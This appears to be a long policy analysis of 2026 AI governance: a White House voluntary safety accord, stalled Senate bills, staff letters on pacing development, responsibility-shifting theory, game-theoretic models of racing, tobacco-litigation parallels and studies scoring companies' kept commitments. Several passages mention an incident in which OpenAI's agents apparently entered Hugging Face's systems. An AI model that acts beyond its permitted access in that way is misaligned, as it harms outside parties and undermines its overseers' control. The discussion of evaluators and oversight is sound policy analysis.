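The accord is broad by the standard of the experiments. Zuckerberg called it something "the whole industry could come to", according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). It covers Meta as well as the companies whose leaders have warned of extinction, so a company could share the credit without having given a warning. But it does not include Chinese developers, so a senator worried about them would not regard the whole industry as covered.

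The accord is probably also shallow. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised to. A company that already employs outside evaluators gives up little by agreeing to employ them. Companies that had neither board oversight nor a second internal team may have to do more. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the agency he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, while his colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate.

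People close to the accord drew opposite conclusions from it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. These views closely match the two beliefs that Kim and colleagues measured. A listener would learn from Amodei that a leading company would accept a law, but might conclude from Sacks that the problem is under control.

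Pollsters could find out which message has more effect on voters by describing the accord to half of a sample before asking everyone about binding standards. If support without the description were 86%, as in the Quinnipiac poll, they would need roughly 2,300 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 83%. Senators are too few and too busy for such an experiment, so the only evidence about them is their actions.

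### Whether the accord stopped a law

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which concerns access to AI models before their release. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill failed. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that the Senate then left Washington and that Warner expected it to be away until after the 3 November elections.

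A voluntary accord and the defeat of a binding bill came on the same day, but the sequence of events before then makes it unlikely that the accord preempted the bill.

Trump's advisers had opposed regulation long before anyone drafted the accord. Fortune (2025) described Sacks and two other White House officials in July 2025 as advocates of rapid deployment and minimal regulation. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and rejected calls for "guardrails".

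Congress was also struggling to agree on any AI law. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation, but Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported a week later that Republicans were divided over it, with no clear way to pass a bill. In June, two Semafor journalists found it hard to imagine a deal that year.

The most promising effort was a set of talks between Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disagreement over how far the bill should go. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators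 wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The talks had stopped by the morning of 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) published *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* before five o'clock, hours before the companies signed anything. Cruz told them that the parties had no agreement and that a committee could take up the bill only after the election, in the lame-duck weeks before the new Congress sits. He said this frustrated him.

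Warner's bill was likely to fail in any case because he had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. If each of 100 senators independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Senators do not decide independently, but one objection is very weak evidence of how many others would have voted for the bill. Cruz also had a competing bill under negotiation, which could have been reason enough to refuse.

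An agreement can influence people before anyone signs it. The press had reported the White House meeting by 24 September, so a senator who expected the companies to promise something there could have lost interest in a compromise that week. That could explain some of the final delay, but not the disagreements of 10 and 11 September or the divisions that spring.

Opposition to regulation more likely produced both outcomes. An administration that does not want a law, but faces alarming incidents and worried voters, has good reason to seek a voluntary agreement instead. Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent failures. The accord may then have made inaction easier to defend, even though it did not cause the inaction.

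The simple model also doesn't easily explain why the companies signed. If a strict federal law had only a 5% chance of passing that autumn, a voluntary step could lower that chance by at most 5 points. If the law would cost a company 100, the step would reduce its expected costs by at most 5, half of what the step costs in the example. The companies may have signed because the accord cost them much less than that, because they feared a law under a later Congress, or because they wanted to please the president. Zuckerberg said they wanted to give the public and their customers confidence in the technology. Anthropic's position fits the model least well, since Amodei was still asking for a binding law two months later.

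The weeks after the election offer a better test than 29 September does. If senators who supported the draft in early September now oppose it and cite the accord as their reason, preemption would be a reasonable explanation. If they still disagree over the same provisions, the accord probably made little difference to them.

### State laws and the accord's first deadlines

AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but California, New York and Illinois still passed laws for the developers of the most capable models. The Illinois law, passed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

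These laws show that voluntary promises do not reliably prevent regulation, though the laws might have come sooner or been stricter without them. To avoid regulation in the United States, an industry has to dissuade fifty state legislatures as well as Congress, and a promise made to a president may have little influence on legislators in California or Illinois.

It is also harder to say what the public lost when the Senate talks stalled, because the draft would have overridden state laws on AI while giving the federal government new powers over dangerous models. Republicans had been divided over this trade, and Semafor attributes the failure of a 2025 attempt to override state laws to opposition within the party. If the accord did help to stop the draft, it also helped to keep some binding state laws in place.

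For anyone who wants binding rules, the worst outcome would be a federal override of state laws that creates no new federal duties. Opponents of state laws could then present the accord as a sufficient replacement, although nobody can enforce it. So far the clearest political use of the accord has been to argue against federal action, but it could be used equally well to argue against state action.

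The companies' progress on the accord was hard to judge for more than two months because its four layers had no dates. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also set dates in January for standards on their internal controls and for reviews by their boards.

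Those dates turned part of a general statement of principles into a commitment that others can check, because a company must have an auditor by the end of the year. It will take longer to establish whether the audits are any good. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace it, and the accord sends the auditor's reports to the company's board but doesn't require that they be shown to the public or to Congress.

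## How warnings move responsibility to governments and rivals

AI companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House while their leaders and staff were asking governments, rivals and society to act. Whether such a request counts as responsibility displacement depends on what the developer could have done alone.

### Displacement and diffusion

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the theory of *moral disengagement* to explain how people with ordinary moral standards harm others without much guilt. He argued that people normally hold back because they would think less of themselves, but that they can escape this self-reproach by changing how they see the act, the damage, the victims or their own part in it.

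Bandura described two ways people obscure their own responsibility. In *displacement of responsibility*, they see someone else, usually an authority, as responsible for what they do, as soldiers may when they follow orders. In *diffusion of responsibility*, so many people share the work or the decision that none of them feels responsible for the result.

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson asked students to punish groups of decision-makers for poor choices by setting the strength of an electric shock, though nobody actually received one. Some students thought they alone determined the shock, while others thought it would be the average of what three supervisors chose. Students who believed they shared the decision set stronger shocks.

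An AI engineer may feel less responsible for this month's training run if they think that Congress should set the pace of development or that the whole industry is to blame. But AI companies don't fit Bandura's idea of displacement exactly, because no government ordered them to build these systems. Instead, the companies hold governments responsible for restraining them.

The theory explains how a belief serves the person who holds it, but it does not show that the belief is false. Soldiers may really have been under orders, and AI companies may really need a law.

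### How ExxonMobil wrote about consumers

The best-documented corporate parallel comes from the oil industry. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes examined 180 documents by ExxonMobil and the companies that formed it. They compared internal papers and peer-reviewed articles with *New York Times* advertorials, which are paid advertisements written like opinion columns.

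They used software to find words and phrases that were unusually common in one group of documents. One standard measure is the log-likelihood ratio:

G² = 2 × [a × ln(a ÷ E₁) + b × ln(b ÷ E₂)]

Here *a* and *b* are the number of times a term appears in each set of documents, and E₁ and E₂ are the counts expected if both sets used it at the same rate. Suppose "consumers" appears 30 times in 25,000 words of advertorials and 10 times in 100,000 words of internal papers. At equal rates, 8 of the 40 uses would be in the advertorials and 32 in the internal papers. G² is then about 56, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Supran and Oreskes also used a program that groups words that tend to occur together, and they read passages to see how the company used the terms.

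The advertorials focused on consumers and their demand for energy, and presented the company as a supplier meeting that demand. The internal and academic documents more often identified burning fossil fuels as the source of global warming. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil's public language had shifted responsibility for it from the industry to its customers.

Comparing what one company wrote for different readers gives stronger evidence than reading its advertisements alone. But advertisements would mention consumers more often than scientific papers even if the company had nothing to hide, and word counts can't show what the writers intended or whether readers changed their minds. ExxonMobil dismissed the research, calling it part of a litigation strategy.

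AI leaders' warnings differ from ExxonMobil's messaging because they place responsibility on a body that can act. Congress could regulate AI companies if it chose to, whereas a single motorist can do almost nothing about the energy system. The leaders also say that their own products are the source of the danger. An AI company that blamed accidents mainly on careless users would be a closer match to ExxonMobil. Researchers could apply the same method to AI if they had the companies' internal documents, which courts sometimes force companies to disclose.

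### What the 2026 appeals ask, and of whom

The staff letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", makes one request, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They argue that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

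The letter's signatories did not promise to do anything or ask their employers to. Supporters see this as a strength because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Fortune (2026) described the request as one for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". By the day after publication, the letter had 1,224 signatories and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies risked little by endorsing it because their staff had addressed it to someone else.

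The signatories explained themselves in different ways. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, praised the letter for asking the government to do what the companies could not do on their own. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that coordination was needed because "no individual actor is *willing* to stop unilaterally" (emphasis added). Only inability would excuse a company, and Gao describes unwillingness. Jason Wolfe, another colleague, wanted to start with more openness about training, internal use of models and safeguards, because the public cannot make democratic decisions without that information. Companies could supply much of it on their own.

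The letter also did not bind the companies whose staff signed it. Meta's chief scientist signed it on the same day that Zuckerberg attacked rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Amodei's September essay is more precise about who should do what. The first step is to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this on its own and called on governments to require it of others. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and some forms of that cooperation need government help. The third requires agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible. Amodei added that the steps need not happen in that order. He also wrote that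 every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which places responsibility on Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

By November, Amodei could report that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He then turned to what a law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his proposals:

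- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
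- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- Further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit in the law he wants, Amodei suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that this wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Lifland works at the project, a forecasting group that favours a longer slowdown. The estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

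In their memo of the same day, Altman and Brockman assign less responsibility to particular parties. They open the memo, which OpenAI published, by saying that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Later they argue that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They would let limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman had already asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards among countries.

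### Four claims, and what each leaves a company to do

The appeals rely on four claims about why the company cannot be solely responsible.

| Claim | What is right about it | What a company can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only government can bind everyone | A company that refuses to join a voluntary agreement can ignore it | Bind itself, in terms that outsiders can check |
| No company can stop alone | One company's restraint does not stop its rivals | Slow its own work, or take precautions that cost little time |
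| A worse actor would build it | Leaving the field does not close it | Demonstrate that it is more careful than the others, after counting how much it speeds them up |
| Society must decide | Engineers have no special authority over how much risk others should bear | Release the information needed to decide, and avoid making the decision irreversible |

Amodei makes the first claim most clearly, arguing that one company that broke from the rest could endanger everyone, however safely the others operated. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from restricting supply together. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this problem when he signed the staff letter. The problem applies to agreements between companies, so it does not prevent one company from restraining itself.

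The second claim could mean that a company can't stop the industry alone or that it can't stop its own training. Only the first is true. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to stop its own training. If others carry on, a pause by one company may reduce the total danger only slightly, but it still removes the danger from that company's own next model.

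Amodei supports the claim about worse actors by arguing that if companies like his held back, authoritarian states might build the technology first. In Bandura's theory this would be *advantageous comparison*, making one's conduct look acceptable by comparing it with something worse. The comparison may still be accurate, but it is hard to check because it concerns a world in which the company never existed. Every developer can also claim to be more careful than its competitors, though they can't all be right.

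Amodei acknowledges that a careful company at the front of the race also speeds it up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without the careful company. The company lowers that chance by 3 percentage points by spreading safer methods, but raises it by 4 by intensifying competition. The chance is then 11%, so the company has made catastrophe more likely despite being safer than all its rivals. To justify its presence, it would have to show that it reduces the risk by more than it increases it.

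The fourth claim, that society must decide, is hard to dispute in principle, but the companies keep building while society deliberates, and each new model changes the options. The claim would be more convincing from a company that published what it knows and refrained from making the decisions it says are not its own.

### Two companies in a race

One can use a simple game to argue that this is a true coordination problem. Two companies each choose whether to pace or race. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

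| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies in July.

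A law can change the result by making racing more expensive. Suppose a company that races pays a fine *f*. If its rival paces, racing now brings 4 − *f*, which is less than 3 when *f* is more than 1. If its rival races, racing brings 1 − *f*, which is less than 0 under the same condition. Any fine above 1 makes pacing the better choice in both cases, as long as the government catches every violation. If it catches a violation with probability *p*, the condition becomes

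p × f > 1

At a 20% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed 5. Evaluators matter to Amodei's plan because they make it easier to see who is racing, so a smaller penalty is enough.

Companies might also pace without a law if they face the same choice many times and can see what the other did. Suppose each company paces until the other races, then races in every later round. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. Pacing forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), while racing first and then being stuck in a race is worth 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good when δ is one third or more. A company that cares moderately about the future would therefore cooperate, unless it expects that racing once would let it win permanently. AI that rapidly improves itself might create that expectation, so voluntary pacing could become harder when it matters most.

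The payoffs are assumptions, and the lone racer's payoff of 4 doesn't fit warnings of extinction, because a company that killed everyone would kill its own leaders and shareholders too. Suppose this risk lowers that payoff to 2. If B paces, A now prefers to pace as well, because 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race. Pacing together and racing together are both stable, so each company mainly needs confidence that the other will pace. Outside evaluators could provide much of that confidence without heavy fines. Executives who believe their own warnings about extinction may therefore face an easier problem than the one they describe, though the original game still fits if each thinks its own racing would be safe.

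The game also allows only two choices, although a company has many options between racing and stopping. In the table, a company that paces alone gets nothing, but a real company doesn't lose its whole business by spending an extra week testing a model. The coordination problem is real for long delays, but it is a poor excuse for neglecting small precautions.

### Why a sincere company and an evasive one ask for the same law

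A company with the payoffs in the first table gains from a law that makes everyone pace, because its payoff rises from 1 to 3. It could have these payoffs just because it prefers a calmer and less expensive competition, even if it doesn't care about the public.

An evasive company may ask for such a law even though it opposes it. Suppose it expects to win the race, so it values mutual racing at 3 and mutual pacing at 2. A law would leave it worse off by 1. Asking for one earns it goodwill from voters and recruits, worth 0.15 after subtracting the effort of asking. If its request has a 5% chance of producing the law, its expected gain is 0.15 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. The sincere company would gain 2 from the law, so its expected gain is 0.15 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25, and both companies have reason to ask.

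If the chance that legislators act rises to 50%, the sincere company gains 1.15 by asking for regulation and the evasive one loses 0.35. With these numbers, the evasive company stops asking once the chance passes 15%. Calls for regulation therefore reveal little about a company's sincerity while legislators are unlikely to act, and more once a bill could pass.

That moment may be approaching in the United States. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton reports that their leaders intend to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. A company could therefore keep supporting a law with little risk that it would be enacted, but it would have to take positions on specific provisions.

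Three tests can help separate sincere companies from evasive ones before then. One is whether a company has failed to take steps that would put it at little disadvantage even if rivals didn't copy them, since the coordination problem cannot explain that failure. OpenAI supports perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability, and it has published its own scores. It could also name a capability level, measured by perplexity, that it will not exceed until specific safeguards are in place. This would hinder it very little while its models remained well below that level, but Altman and Brockman named no first limit.

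Anthropic does better on evaluators, since it gave them access before any law required it. It is harder to judge why its voluntary waiting period is 14 days when Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A longer wait could ruin a company that adopted it alone, as the first game implies, or Anthropic may prefer to postpone the expense. Estimates of what each extra week would cost Anthropic could help show which explanation is right.

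The second test concerns *promises that depend on rivals*. Such promises are reasonable in a prisoner's dilemma and can solve it. If A and B each promise to pace whenever the other does, and both can check, each gets 3. But the conditions need to be specific. Rivals can accept an offer like "We will wait 60 days if Google and Anthropic do the same, with these evaluators confirming it." "We will slow down when the world is ready" is too vague, because the company can always say that the world isn't ready. A condition that China must join is more specific but could take years to meet, so a company that relies on it should also explain what it will do in the meantime.

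The third is *support for specific bills*, including ones that would restrict the company itself. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how pacing would work. He says it is easy to favour the idea and much harder to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it. A company that supports a bill has to commit to one of those mechanisms.

In his November essay, Amodei backed the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts by name, according to Mowshowitz. All three bills are meant to keep advanced chips or chipmaking equipment out of China, so they mainly restrict chip companies and Anthropic's foreign competitors. For developers, he offered an outline of principles, which is weak evidence of willingness to accept binding rules. Anthropic provides further evidence in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where it says it has supported state laws that require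 developers to disclose their safety practices, and argues that "addressing AI risks cannot wait for action in Washington". It opposes a federal override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

None of these tests is conclusive, since a sincere company might reject a badly written bill and an evasive one might take easy steps for show. But a company that fails all three would struggle to attribute its conduct to a coordination problem.

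### Karpf's objection to the evaluators

Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, thinks Amodei wrongly leaves responsibility with the industry. In his response to the September essay, he argues that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself through proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise when they become inconvenient. His main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors to be there, and that large fines back them up.

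Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's misleading accounts. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take back any authority over it held by METR, the evaluation group that Amodei named as an example.

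Karpf also identifies a government body that could act without a new law. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who said the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. If she is right, companies that say Congress must act first are overlooking an existing authority, though the FTC's powers are less clear over training decisions than over deceptive products.

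In his November essay, Amodei came close to replying to Karpf, though he did not address him. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote. He asked for a legal requirement that every frontier company have evaluators, and for government power to block training. In September he had already wanted governments to require the evaluators, so Karpf overstates the case when he writes that Amodei believes we ought to trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman and Brockman would presumably answer that a careful company cannot realistically go much further until its rivals have to follow.

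These replies do not settle Karpf's practical questions. A legal requirement would stop Anthropic from removing the evaluators, but it wouldn't make them independent if the company still chose and paid them. A public fund financed by a levy on all frontier companies would help, as would a rule against taking a job at a company soon after evaluating it. Lifland, whose group thinks Amodei's plans don't go far enough, supports embedded evaluators and giving the government power to block models. He expects decisions to block models to be contested, but considers that better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

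Critics can accuse a company of self-regulation if it acts alone and of shifting responsibility if it asks for a law. The company can answer both complaints by doing what it can now and supporting a law that would require it to continue.

### When a warning protects a company in court

Warnings can also move legal responsibility by changing who pays for harm. The classic case is *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. She, and later her family, sued three cigarette companies, arguing among other things that they had failed to warn her properly.

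From 1966, Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets, which the industry had once resisted. In 1969 it added that states could not impose their own requirements "based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labelled cigarettes. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that this preempted, or blocked, lawsuits claiming that companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their advertising after the 1969 law took effect. People could still sue over false statements, broken promises about the product or a conspiracy to hide the facts.

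The trial jury had already found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, but that Cipollone was 80% responsible for her illness because she had knowingly taken the risk. Under New Jersey law, that share ruled out damages on the claim about warnings.

An AI executive's essay does not protect a company the way the cigarette label did, because the label's protection came from an act of Congress. A company also can't easily argue that the public accepted the risk. A smoker who reads a label can stop buying cigarettes, but Hugging Face did not choose to have OpenAI's agents in its systems, and cancelling a subscription would not protect anyone from a catastrophe. The argument would work better against customers who used a model in a way its developer had warned against.

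Companies could seek legal protection like the tobacco industry's by asking for a federal law that ends their liability once they meet the official standard. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. This counts against the view that his proposals are a way of shedding responsibility. He also wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault. That principle is common, but it allowed the jury to assign most of the blame to Cipollone.

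American law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks of investing in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. The warnings in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 therefore help protect it from shareholders who later claim they weren't told of the risks. They don't give it the same protection against claims by people outside the company who are harmed by its models. The warnings are also poor evidence of candour, since a company that left out serious risks could be liable for the omission.

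Even in a prospectus, a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned about security problems in general terms without disclosing one it had found. An AI company whose models have entered outside systems would take a similar risk if it told investors only that this might happen.

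### When a warning proves what the company knew

Cigarette labels aside, a public warning can make a company easier to sue. Someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so an executive's speech about dangerous models can help prove that the company knew of the danger. Some courts also award extra damages to punish a company that knew of a serious risk and disregarded it.

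A company's public warnings can become evidence against it, as in the Florida attorney general's action against OpenAI. A state trying to prove that OpenAI knew its products could be dangerous can begin with Altman's public statements since 2015. If the company had said nothing, the state would have to look for evidence of that knowledge in internal emails.

A general warning is still weak evidence that a company knew about a specific danger. Altman's statement that superhuman AI might end humanity does not show that OpenAI knew a particular version of ChatGPT would harm a particular user. A test report that described the fault before the release would be much stronger evidence. Lawyers therefore have reason to worry less about essays on extinction than about detailed incident reports, although the reports are more useful to regulators and other developers. In the hypocrisy experiments, too,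 only an admission of the specific wrong softened people's judgment, and that kind of admission is the most damaging to a company in court.

Legislators could reduce this conflict by protecting the act of reporting but not the conduct reported. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report certain unintentional mistakes can avoid a penalty, unless the mistake involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could prevent plaintiffs from using a prompt incident report as proof of negligence but let them prove it by other means. Without such a rule, Amodei's proposed duty to disclose serious incidents would at least stop companies that report their failures from being at a legal disadvantage to those that keep quiet.

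## Whether AI companies keep the commitments they make

The researchers and campaign groups that track AI companies' promises cannot demand internal documents as a court can, so they judge companies mostly by what the companies publish.

### From a promise to a score

The most detailed study of this kind, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to President Biden's White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until laws covered the same issues.

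They split the promises into 30 items, using the White House's own wording, and wrote a criterion for passing each one. They then searched each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies for evidence published by the end of 2024, with some help from an AI search tool. Two of them separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every item, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company's score is the share of items it passed:

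score = items passed ÷ 30

Checking whether companies keep their commitments can take considerable judgment. For example, the companies promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. Nobody can check this promise as written, because it doesn't specify what empowering a team involves. Wang and colleagues therefore required a company to name such a team and to have documents showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

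Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, passed the item on empowering a trust and safety team. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe scored 0 because it described an AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence that the team had any power. Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, which also earned a 0. Anthropic called safety work a company-wide goal, but the researchers found nothing about empowering a trust and safety team. The average score on the item was therefore 12.5%, and passing it added 3.3 percentage points to Google's and Inflection's overall scores.

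The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations of company and item, or 75.6%. Two people who marked at random and passed about half the items would agree about 50% of the time, so the scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises.

### How the 16 companies scored

The companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the search for evidence ended.

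| Promise | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark audio and images made by AI, so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have people attack the models to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*) | 3 | 35% |
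| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 3 | 23% |

The paper also gives a lower average, 17%, for protecting weights. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores 100% in the table but zero in the text. Changing its score to zero lowers the average from 22.9% to 16.7%. Protecting weights is the weakest area on either figure, which matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

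The results also depend on the averaging method. If every item counts equally, publication affects the average more than twice as much as weight security, because it has seven items instead of three. If each of the eight promises counts equally, the overall average falls to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher (69%) than those that signed in September (44.6%). The researchers suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway. All 16 companies passed the item on reporting what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models.

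### What public documents miss

Scoring by disclosure can make a company look worse than it is. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, so a company could keep the others without telling the public. It may have good reasons to stay silent, especially about how it protects its model weights, and it may not be allowed to reveal what it has told a government. A zero in the study means that the researchers did not find enough evidence that the company kept a promise, which does not show that the company broke the promise.

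The method can also give companies too much credit. Anthropic passed all four items on marking audio and images because it made no models that produce them. Without those items, it would have passed 20 of 26, or 77%, and OpenAI's lead over it would have grown from about three percentage points to six. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta passed the item on protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

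Documents can also remain available after the arrangements they describe have ended. Inflection passed the item on trust and safety teams, but most of its staff had moved to Microsoft in March 2024, nine months before the search for evidence ended.

Asking the companies directly would not settle whether they kept their commitments. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it published details of its models, but it had promised to share more than the public already knew. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people to report security flaws, but did not specify that it covered AI. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises define what counts as keeping them and require companies to report publicly on their progress. The White House accord of September 2026 does not require such reports.

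### The Seoul commitments

The promises that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a *safety framework* by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

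AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, includes a clause that gives companies a way out by letting them change their approach if they publish their reasons. A post from the time, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the agreement but complained that people paid almost no attention to what such frameworks said or whether companies followed them.

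The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, reported just after the deadline that most of the 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to deliver some part of what they promised. By December 2025, according to the evaluation group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had joined the agreement and 12 companies had published frameworks, including ten of the original 16. The other six were not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Z.ai.

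These findings are compatible because they come from different tests. Meta published a framework days before the deadline, so it passes a test of whether companies published one, but The Midas Project also checked whether each framework contained everything the company had promised.

### The AI Safety Index

Neither test measures how good a framework is. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure this in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The latest edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, harm that products are already causing and protection for whistleblowers.

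The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety tests and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the results across the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, with plus and minus grades in between.

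| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Plans for controlling future AI | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B− |
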